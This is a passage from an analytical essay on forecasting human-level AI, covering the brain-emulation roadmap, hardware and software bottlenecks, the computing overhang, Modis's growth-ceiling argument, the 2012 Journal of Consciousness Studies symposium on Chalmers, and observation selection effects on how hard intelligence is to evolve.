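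Chalmers relied on this point in 2012 when he answered the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who thought that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI with little theory, and that the theory might come later, once researchers had an emulation to experiment on.

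Brain emulation assumes scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on every small-scale detail. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without tracking individual atoms. Predicting turbulent water, however, requires simulating even its smallest movements. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation would be infeasible unless the brain has scale separation at some level between the atom and the whole organ, and they don't claim to know that it does. They propose testing this by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and comparing each version with the original.

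### Scanning, translation and simulation

The scanning would destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it after death, cut it into sections 50 nanometres thick and image each section with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so workshop participants agreed that each volume element, or voxel, should measure 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A human brain contains more than 10²¹ such voxels. The microscopes available in 2008 could image a million voxels a second, so ten cubic millimetres of tissue would have taken around 200 years.

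Sandberg and Bostrom therefore imagined doing the work on an industrial scale. A thousand cutting machines, each ten times as fast as the existing ones, would section a brain in three and a half years. A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each would then image the tenth of the volume that needs full detail. Together they would record 10¹² voxels a second, so the time needed is

1.1 × 10²⁰ / 10¹² = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds,

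or about three and a half years. They thought that engineers could build thousand-beam microscopes within ten years, partly because chipmakers were already paying for similar machines. Nothing in this plan requires a scientific discovery, which is why it reads like engineering.

The next step, translation, turns the images into a model. Software has to align the sections, trace every cell through them, find the synapses (where neurons pass signals to one another), and identify the cell types. In 2008 people did most of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, so one person working without a break would need at least 160 billion years to trace one. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that software could take over this work.

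They were less confident about the last part of translation, giving each modelled neuron and synapse the right numerical properties. They called this the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting scans. An image can show where a synapse is without showing how strongly it acts. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, and they look the same as active ones in electron micrographs, so the scan would also have to detect the receptor chemically. One database of the time recorded 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic properties of neurons. Researchers had measured the electrical ones by stimulating cells and recording their responses, which they can't do with a preserved brain. They would have to infer the electrical properties from shape and chemistry, and nobody had shown that this was possible in general.

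In the third step, a computer runs the model, together with a simulated or robotic body and an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the body and environment would add little to the computing load. One existing brain simulation had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, and took about 100 minutes to compute one second of activity. Another, from 2005, had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about the size of a human brain, and took 50 days to compute one second. Its programmer had saved memory by regenerating the connections as needed instead of storing them, so the method was ill-suited to copying a real brain. Neither simulation used a scan of an actual brain.

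### Levels of detail and their dates

How much computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it has to include. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. They range from abstract modules like those of classic AI at level 1 to quantum interactions within and between molecules at level 11. Abstract models need little computing power but a great deal of understanding, while molecular models rely on well-known laws but require an enormous amount of computation. In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough, though two participants had more hope for abstract models and two thought that early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9.

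For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the number of parts, the operations each part needs and the number of time steps per second. They then extended price trends to find the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy a powerful enough computer. Processing power per dollar rises tenfold every 6.4 years on the cautious trend, which is for ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years on the optimistic trend, which is for supercomputers.

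| Level | What the model adds | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year, cautious trend | Earliest year, optimistic trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
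| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The figures are rough. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations for each and a thousand steps a second. These multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the total they give. The error matters little, because a factor of ten moves the projected date by only about four to six years.

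The choice of level and trend matters far more. Within the range most of the workshop favoured, the dates run from 2019 to 2087. A project with a billion dollars to spend instead of a million could have its computer 19 years earlier on the cautious trend, or 11 years earlier on the optimistic one. Sandberg and Bostrom drew the "rough conclusion" that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, with simple mammals one to two decades earlier. On the cautious trend, only the billion-dollar project would have its computer in time for human emulation by then, in about 2049.

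All the dates in the table are estimates of when someone could afford the computers to run the model, assuming that computer prices keep falling at the same rate, not of when the model would exist. Sandberg and Bostrom tentatively estimated ten years for faster microscopes, but they had no trend from which to predict when researchers could infer what neurons do from images of them.

### Possibility and prediction

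Chalmers used emulation mainly to show that human-level AI is possible within centuries, not to predict how it would arrive. According to a report in The New Atlantis, he said in a talk that simulated evolution was the most plausible way to a singularity. In 2012 he cited the roadmap's suggestion that emulation might arrive within decades, but said he was "a little skeptical" of that.

In their survey chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that brain emulation would mostly require scaling up existing technologies, such as microscopy and large simulations of cortex. They concluded that its arrival might be easier to predict than that of de novo AI.

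The roadmap gives this claim only partial support. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the necessary technologies by who had a reason to pay for them. Computers improve because of a mass market, so their progress is fairly easy to extrapolate. Microscopy and image processing depend more on research budgets. A few other technologies, including handling huge amounts of tissue and measuring functional properties from images, had hardly any use outside emulation. They considered these the hardest to forecast, partly because few people worked on them. An emulation needs every one of these technologies, so a good forecast for computers isn't enough to forecast emulation. They thought extra funding could easily buy more microscopes and processors, but would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

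The order in which the technologies mature also affects how much warning people would get. If computing power matures last, researchers will emulate larger and larger animals as computers improve, and people will have warning of human emulation. If image interpretation or neural modelling matures last, the necessary computers and microscopes will already be available. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that small projects might then move rapidly from emulating simple organisms to complex ones, leaving little time to prepare.

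Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only that brain emulation was easier to forecast than de novo AI, which could still be true of poor emulation forecasts if forecasts of de novo AI were even worse. Such a modest advantage gives little reason to trust any particular date.

### Plasticity and complexity

Two of the 2012 replies to Chalmers expressed doubt that anyone could copy a brain in the near future. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that uploading, the transfer of a person's brain processes to a computer, would be very difficult because neurons are plastic. Unlike the fixed components of a machine, they adapt to new situations.

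Sandberg and Bostrom had already treated plasticity as essential. They wrote that an emulation whose synapses could not change would probably be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. They thought it very likely that an emulation would have to include how synapses adapt rapidly to repeated firing, but expected this to take only one to three extra variables per synapse. New neurons and the slow regrowth of branches and synapses would be harder to model, though an emulation run for only a few days could probably ignore the new neurons. They left open how much chemistry long-term learning requires. About 200 chemical species take part in synaptic plasticity, and lasting changes also involve switching genes on and off. But many of these reactions may be redundant versions of a few basic functions, in which case a simple model would be enough.

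A program can change the properties of a modelled neuron as easily as it can hold them fixed, so plasticity doesn't rule out emulation in principle. The difficulty is finding the rules of change and deciding how much molecular detail they need. If learning can't be modelled without proteins and gene expression, the required level moves from 5 to 7, which adds 25 years on the roadmap's cautious trend and 15 on the optimistic one. Scans would also have to detect proteins, which is a bigger problem than the extra computing because electron microscopes show little of a cell's chemistry.

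Greenfield's target was also more demanding than the one Chalmers needed. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, from a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do. A species generic emulation would be enough for human-level AI, even if the scan lost the person's memories. But it would still need working plasticity to form new ones, so the distinction answers only part of Greenfield's doubt.

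Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, raised the more general doubt that the brain may be too complex for people to emulate "before long", as the first premise requires. Chalmers answered that he had allowed centuries for this reason. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He said another century should be more than enough for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture. He allowed a third century for embodiment and interaction with an environment, which takes the estimate to about 2300. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science", but thought them reasonable.

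This timetable is some 250 years longer than the roadmap's rough conclusion, and Chalmers didn't derive it from any trend. It protects the premise against most kinds of complexity because it gives instruments and computers a long time to improve. The exception is a brain with no scale separation above the level of single molecules. Emulating it would take 10⁴³ operations a second, which the roadmap puts in 2111 at the earliest, and only if the price trends of 2008 last for another century. Chalmers didn't discuss that case, but he saw little reason to think that the brain's intelligent processes are too complex to emulate within centuries.

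### The field in 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and that including overlapping fields would probably bring the total to no more than 5,000. They also report that researchers can now record from most of a larval zebrafish's brain, or from about a million cortical neurons in a mouse, by imaging the calcium that enters active cells. In 2008 the limit was a few thousand neurons. Across all methods, and adjusting for speed, the amount of data researchers can record from living brains has risen about a hundredfold.

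The mapping of brain structure has advanced too. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In 2008 the only one was for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. By 2025 researchers had completed several for adult fruit flies. They had also imaged whole zebrafish larvae in enough detail to see synapses, and were correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 for the zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain would cost ten trillion dollars. That figure is probably too low, since mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate, and people still have to check the tracing.

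Computing has become less of an obstacle. A single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and simplified models on large clusters have approached the scale of the human brain. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected storing the model to be easier than running it in real time, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware limits for mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of communication between processors, rather than raw processing power.

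Modellers' larger problem is a lack of data. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Very few datasets combine structure and activity from the same individual, and most connectomes contain little information about molecules. Researchers still cannot reliably infer what neurons do from how they are connected, which is much the same problem that Sandberg and Bostrom identified in 2008 as the hardest.

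The worm is the clearest test of whether emulation is an engineering problem. Its connectome dates from 1986 and its nervous system is tiny by the standards of modern computers, so neither scanning the wiring nor running the model has been the obstacle. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no barrier to attempting an invertebrate emulation, although they noted that the worm's small neurons made electrical measurements difficult. By 2025 models of the worm with simulated bodies could reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the fruit fly's brain reproduced the known dynamics of some circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues still list validated emulations of worms, flies and zebrafish larvae as a future goal. They add that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, and that nobody knows which biological details one must include. The goal of emulation turned out to be less well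 defined than it had seemed, which weakens the contrast that made emulation look predictable.

Slow progress in such a small field could result from neglect as much as difficulty, and it is not evidence that emulation is impossible. Nor does it contradict Chalmers's estimate of centuries. Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim holds up less well, because the parts of the work that follow a trend have advanced quickly, but the part that needed a discovery still lacks one.

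The most capable AI systems are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of data rather than copy from scanned brains. Sandberg and Bostrom had recognized that AI might overtake emulation and remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for pursuing emulation, but they thought that powerful AI could also speed up neuroscience. AI has already done so on a small scale. Zanichelli and colleagues credit AI-driven tracing, along with faster microscopes, for much of the fall in the cost of a connectome.

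## Hardware trends and the software bottleneck, 2010–2012

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when brain emulation would arrive by extending price trends for computers, as earlier writers had done for AI in general. The trend was usually Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. If the doubling continues, anyone with an estimate of the brain's computing power can work out when a machine of equal power will be cheap.

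In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's power at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could manage a few million MIPS, but he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait until the power was affordable. His forecast for AI also relied on the claim that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines.

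Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg, who had co-written the emulation roadmap, examined this reasoning in a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They found versions of it in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge, and summarised it in three steps:

1. Within several decades, continued exponential improvement in hardware will make more processing power than a human brain has inexpensive.
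2. Once that power is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

Sandberg's summary of their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gives a slightly different version, which allows thirty years for the software and ends with an intelligence explosion by 2070. The extra ten years are easy to add because a trend in chip prices can't be used to predict how long programmers will take.

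### From dating AI to predicting what follows it

Chalmers rejected the second step. He thought the history of AI suggested that software was the biggest bottleneck, since people still had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He therefore considered hardware extrapolation "not a good guide" to when AI would arrive. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) opened their survey chapter by listing things they would not assume, including that Moore's law would continue, that hardware determines software progress, and that a faster computer necessarily thinks faster. They wanted to avoid a detailed story about the future, because a story with many steps can be improbable even if each step is probable. Yudkowsky, whose 1996 date had come from hardware trends, later wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

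None of these papers concluded that hardware was irrelevant. Chalmers still needed machines much faster than the brain to justify "soon after" in his third premise, and Muehlhauser and Salamon listed more hardware as something that could speed AI up. But hardware's main role in the argument was now to show what might happen once somebody had written the software.

In an extended abstract, Salamon (2011) applied the idea of a software bottleneck to the question of how rapidly AI design might proceed after the first human-level AI. A brain runs at a fixed rate, but people can copy a program or move it to a faster computer. She noted that most AI researchers suspected that software was the bottleneck. If they were right, hardware able to run the software at far more than human speed might already exist by the time someone designed it. A software bottleneck therefore makes an early date for AI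 less likely, but rapid change afterwards more likely.

### How much hardware helps research

Shulman and Sandberg considered how much advances in hardware had improved AI. Sandberg reported a weak but real link in many fields. Faster machines had brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. They let researchers use larger datasets and search for new algorithms by artificial evolution. Cheap computing also helped indirectly, because the industry it created drew clever people into computer science.

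Better software often produced larger jumps than better hardware. Sandberg pointed out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can say what a billionfold improvement in intelligence would be. If each tenfold increase in computing power improved a program by the same fixed amount, a billionfold increase would bring only nine such improvements. Progress would then look modest next to the growth in hardware, even if hardware had caused all of it. The figures are evidence against Moravec's claim if it means that performance rises in proportion to computing power, but not if it means only that performance rises whenever computing power does.

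Sandberg attributed this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, meaning steps that people have to take one after another. The necessary inventions are rare, and researchers must design an experiment, run it and wait for the result before they know what to try next. He thought ten thousand people working for a year probably couldn't beat a thousand people working for ten years. If so, more money and computers wouldn't bring the software much sooner, and progress would be slow, intermittent and hard to predict.

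### The computing overhang

If hardware is the limiting factor, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The first system will use nearly all the computing power they can get, leaving little for more copies, so any intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as their hardware does.

If software is the limiting factor, computers will keep improving after they are powerful enough to run an AI. By the time someone writes the program, much more computing power will be available than one copy needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang", and Muehlhauser and Salamon called it a computing overhang. The owners of the hardware could run many copies at once, or perhaps a faster or larger version.

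As an illustration, suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that the software arrives 20 years after one copy first became affordable. There have been ten doublings in that time, so the original cost of one copy now buys

2^(20/2) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies.

Had the software been ready at the start, the same budget would have bought one copy. It would have taken 20 years of cheaper hardware to reach 1,024, during which people could have watched the number rise and adapted to it. The result is sensitive to both assumptions, as these rounded figures show:

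| Delay before the software arrives | Copies if power per dollar doubles every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 102 | 32 |
| 30 years | 32,768 | 1,024 | 181 |

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

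He also thought the late version was more dangerous. After a long run of disappointments, few institutions would be prepared for a sudden success. There would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever had it first would have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. He considered three remedies, none of them promising. People could try to remove the software bottleneck now, but if that were easy someone would have done it. They could slow Moore's law, which nobody would want to do. Or they could work harder on brain emulation, hoping it would arrive while computers were still the limit. That might fail too, because if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, emulations would also have an overhang.

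The argument's weak point is its account of what the copies can do. Sandberg treated an AI's effective intelligence as proportional to the hardware it runs on, whether the hardware makes it faster, more capable or more numerous. But he had explained the software's late arrival by saying that extra researchers can do little to speed up a sequence of rare insights. If so, the same probably applies to extra copies of an AI that is no more intelligent than people. A thousand copies might do a great deal of work without making the next generation of AI arrive a thousand times sooner.

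Running an AI faster would help more than running more copies of it. A single copy running 1,024 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, although its experiments would not go any faster. But cheaper computing doesn't always make a program run faster. Manufacturers can double the computing power per dollar by putting more processors side by side, which speeds up a program only if its work divides into parts that can run at the same time.

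The surplus hardware also has to be suitable. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an analysis that uses chess programs, notes that some algorithms may run only on specialised processing units. It adds that if AI depends on such units, older computers are useless and the overhang shrinks until factories have made enough of the units.

The gradual version also has a gap. Sandberg assumed that the first project would already be running on about as much hardware as it could afford, but a team that had just demonstrated human-level AI could presumably raise more money and rent computers that others had been using. An early transition could therefore be sharper than one would expect from hardware prices alone.

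### Modis's ceiling

Everyone so far had taken it for granted that hardware would keep improving for some time, even if they declined to assume any particular rate. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis did not. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, his chapter for Eden and colleagues, he argued that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

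M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is half complete, and a sets the steepness. The rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth that remains. Nearly all of the growth remains at the beginning, so the curve is nearly exponential at first and flattens as the remaining growth runs out.

Modis asked how far a process must grow before its S-curve can be distinguished from an exponential. When the process has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds the S-curve by p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. The gap is 11% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 13%, and 100% when p is 50%. Modis takes 15% as the gap at which nobody could confuse the two curves, and at that point the ceiling is a little over seven times the current level.

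That calculation can only give a minimum, because the data look much the same whether an exponential trend has covered a tenth of its range or a millionth. To get a maximum, Modis adds that a process can't have a serious impact on society until it reaches about 10% of its final size. He supports this with three cases. American oil production became important in the early 1930s, when the cumulative total was about 7% of its eventual ceiling. World population began to grow explosively around 1850, at about 8%. He estimates that Moore's law had reached about 12.5% at the time of writing. The lowest of these figures implies growth by a factor of at most 14, which he thinks is far too little for the singularity Kurzweil had predicted for the middle of this century.

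Moore's law can't serve as evidence of a ceiling here, because Modis required his fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s. He did so because everyone expected the law to end eventually and Moore himself foresaw only three more generations of chips. Even if the transistor count doubled with each generation, it would rise only eightfold. The count has since gone well past that. Poulson, the Intel processor that Modis expected to confirm his curve in 2012, had 3.1 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has about 80 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the H100 is a graphics processor and Modis was counting microprocessors, but developers now train AI on chips of this kind.

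Kurzweil had anticipated the objection, and Modis reports two of his answers. The first is that exponential trends will bend, but only after the singularity, when it no longer matters. The second is that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over and begins a new S-curve. Computing offers some support for the second answer. For decades, smaller transistors switched faster without producing more heat per unit of area. When that stopped, designers turned to specialised circuits, such as the matrix-multiplication units in graphics processors, and AI programs continued to get faster.

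Modis replied that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. In his model, each new technology lasts longer than the one before until the larger curve is half complete, and then each lasts less time. He applied this to Microsoft's operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest, Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if its successor appeared in 2012. He inferred that Windows technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by then. This inference is weak, because a company can shorten a product's life for many reasons, including a poor reception. His general point is sounder, since physical limits guarantee some ceiling, but it doesn't establish how high that ceiling is.

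Modis also thought that demand for computing power would run out before physical limits were reached. Kurzweil had forecast an ultimate computing power of 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Modis expected the real figure to fall short by a factor of at least 10²⁵, mostly because people would stop wanting more, as they have stopped wanting faster cars. Even so, his upper limit of 10²⁵ operations a second matches what Sandberg and Bostrom estimated was necessary to emulate a human brain with its neurotransmitters and metabolites.

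Muehlhauser and Salamon didn't assume that hardware would keep growing exponentially, so Modis's objection doesn't refute them, but a ceiling on hardware would limit the overhang. If only an eightfold improvement remained after one copy became affordable, the same money would never buy more than eight copies, however late the software was. A ceiling would also make possible the case that Sandberg found hard to argue for, in which hardware stalls just short of what AI needs, so that AI arrives late because of hardware and with no computing power to spare.

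### Has hardware been waiting for software?

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in its original sense, a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software for them exists. Other writers have since used it differently. In *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, it means that new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than old ones did, which can happen even when every computer is busy. The 2010 argument rested on the narrower assumption that computing power would pile up while AI researchers lacked the ideas to use it.

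The recent history of AI looks more like a hardware shortage. In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that deep learning would soon be unable to keep increasing its use of computing at the previous decade's rate, because training is expensive, AI chips are in limited supply and traffic among very many processors is difficult to manage. These are problems for people whose software can already use more hardware than they can get.

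There was little sign of the forecast slowdown by the middle of the decade, when the computing power behind language models was growing roughly fourfold a year. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, falling prices account for growth by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year to explain the rest. Companies that increase their spending this quickly are not leaving surplus hardware to accumulate.

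*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a comparison by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.788 million processor-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. The final run for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 30.84 million hours, eleven times as many, on more powerful chips. Better algorithms let DeepSeek achieve strong performance with much less computing. This is an overhang in the encyclopedia's sense, because better software made existing hardware go further. It isn't quite the surplus that Shulman and Sandberg described, because export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips and its own machines weren't idle.

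Epoch AI also finds support for the view that some algorithmic advances show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers with small computers might have overlooked such methods or seen little reason to pursue them, which makes it harder to separate the hardware and software bottlenecks. Chalmers was right that hardware would not be enough without the right algorithms, but some of those algorithms could be shown to work only with a great deal of hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes for its model that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power and half from better software. The even split is a round assumption rather than a measurement, but it is very different from the view that hardware had advanced rapidly while software hardly improved.

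So Shulman and Sandberg's expected route to an overhang does not describe the present well. Their conclusion about copies may still hold, for a reason missing from their argument. They compared the hardware available with the hardware needed to run an AI, but a modern system needs far more computing power to train than to run. A developer can therefore use all its hardware for training, then run a very large number of copies on the same hardware once training ends. The pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, puts the number in the millions for a language model that reaches human-level performance.

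A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common approximation, training a model with N parameters takes 6N operations for each token in the training data, and running it takes 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. The computation used to train on D tokens would therefore be enough to process 3D tokens afterwards, whatever the size of the model. If training uses 15 trillion tokens and takes 100 days, the same machines could process 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. At ten tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run about 520,000 copies. The number would be lower if the machines ran the model less efficiently than they trained it, which often happens because generating text one token at a time makes heavy demands on memory.

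Sandberg expected an early singularity to be gentle because the first AI would use up its makers' hardware. But if training, rather than running the AI, uses up the hardware, the same machines could run hundreds of thousands of copies within days, even if the software had not been delayed and no computers had been idle beforehand.

The copies would still have to share that hardware with their own research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Testing a new algorithm often means training a model with it, and beyond some point adding researchers may not speed up progress without more computing power. In the illustration above, running all 520,000 copies takes every machine the developer has, so the copies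 would have none left for testing their ideas.

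## The journal symposium of 2012 and Chalmers's reply

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium in which critics could say which of Chalmers's premises they rejected. The guest editor, Uziel Awret, and Chalmers had agreed on the project at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. Awret asked philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others for commentaries, and received enough to fill two issues.

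The 26 articles had 28 authors, including nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. In his reply, Chalmers sorted 25 of the articles by their attitude to a singularity. He didn't place the remaining one, by the philosopher Richard Brown, which was about consciousness. He also sorted all 26 by subject. Combining his two lists gives this table:

| Attitude to a singularity | Articles | Mainly about whether a singularity or AI will happen | Mainly about something else |
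|---|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedly in favour | About 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sympathetic | About 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | About 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Not placed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Fifteen of the 26 articles were favourable, but eleven of those were mainly about something else, such as personal identity, science fiction or how to confine an AI. Among the twelve that asked whether there would be a singularity or human-level AI at all, eight were sceptical. Six of the eight AI researchers were favourable, in contrast to the "overall skepticism" of the AAAI panel in 2009. This contrast is weak evidence of a change in the profession, because the editor had invited many of the contributors.

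Only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with the premises in detail. Of the others, Susan Greenfield thought AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought it would lack a culture. Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with information processing. If understanding is what matters, one can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. If bodies and culture matter, engineers can give the AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate an environment along with the brain. He admitted that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. It might also take more time, because an AI that has to learn from the physical world can't learn faster than events happen there.

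The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred to measure what it claims to. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still track something people care about, so an explosion in intelligence measured that way would matter. Dennett also thought society's dependence on the internet was a more pressing subject, and another contributor thought the same of environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers thought even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

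### Was evolution lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), who were sympathetic to Chalmers's conclusion, gave the most detailed examination of a single premise in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Chalmers had argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this ignores an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only where intelligence evolved.

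Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that intelligence is "non-hard", and evolves on most planets that have life, with the hypothesis that it is "hard", and evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't seem to favour one hypothesis over the other, and if intelligence is hard, engineers may have no better prospects of creating it than evolution had on all the other planets.

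How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main theories with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this setup, find that your room is one of the first ten, and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

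On the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers who actually exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of it if the coin landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are then equally likely.

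The two theories give very different results for evolution. If you reason as a random member of the class of evolved intelligent beings, your existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because every member of that class comes from a planet where it did. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who began equally confident that evolving intelligence is hard and that it is not should come to consider the second hypothesis 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the first, because it implies so many more observers. Even if all the other evidence made the first hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable, that person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

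Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption, which the conclusion depends on, has other odd consequences. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain of it. So they also ask what the evolutionary record can show without the assumption.

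The selection effect guarantees only that each innovation necessary for human intelligence arose once, among our own ancestors, so cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, are evidence of how hard that ability is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One crow, named Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving a clever animal from one with a primitive nervous system therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

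Luck could still have played a part before and after that stretch of evolution. Nervous systems evolved only once, and octopuses, crows and humans all inherited them. Their common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, much as the eyes of very different animals all rely on proteins that their common ancestor already had. No other living species has reached the human level, perhaps because humans took over the niche and drove the other hominids to extinction, or perhaps because the last step is very hard. A crow's brain might be like a chess program, which plays superbly but can't easily be turned into anything more general. In slides for a talk, Shulman listed the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves easily, there is a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and people, or the common ancestor's brain was, by luck, easy to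 extend.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter defined a hard step as one that would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where intelligence evolves before the habitable period T runs out, the share where it has already evolved by time t is therefore

(t/T)ⁿ.

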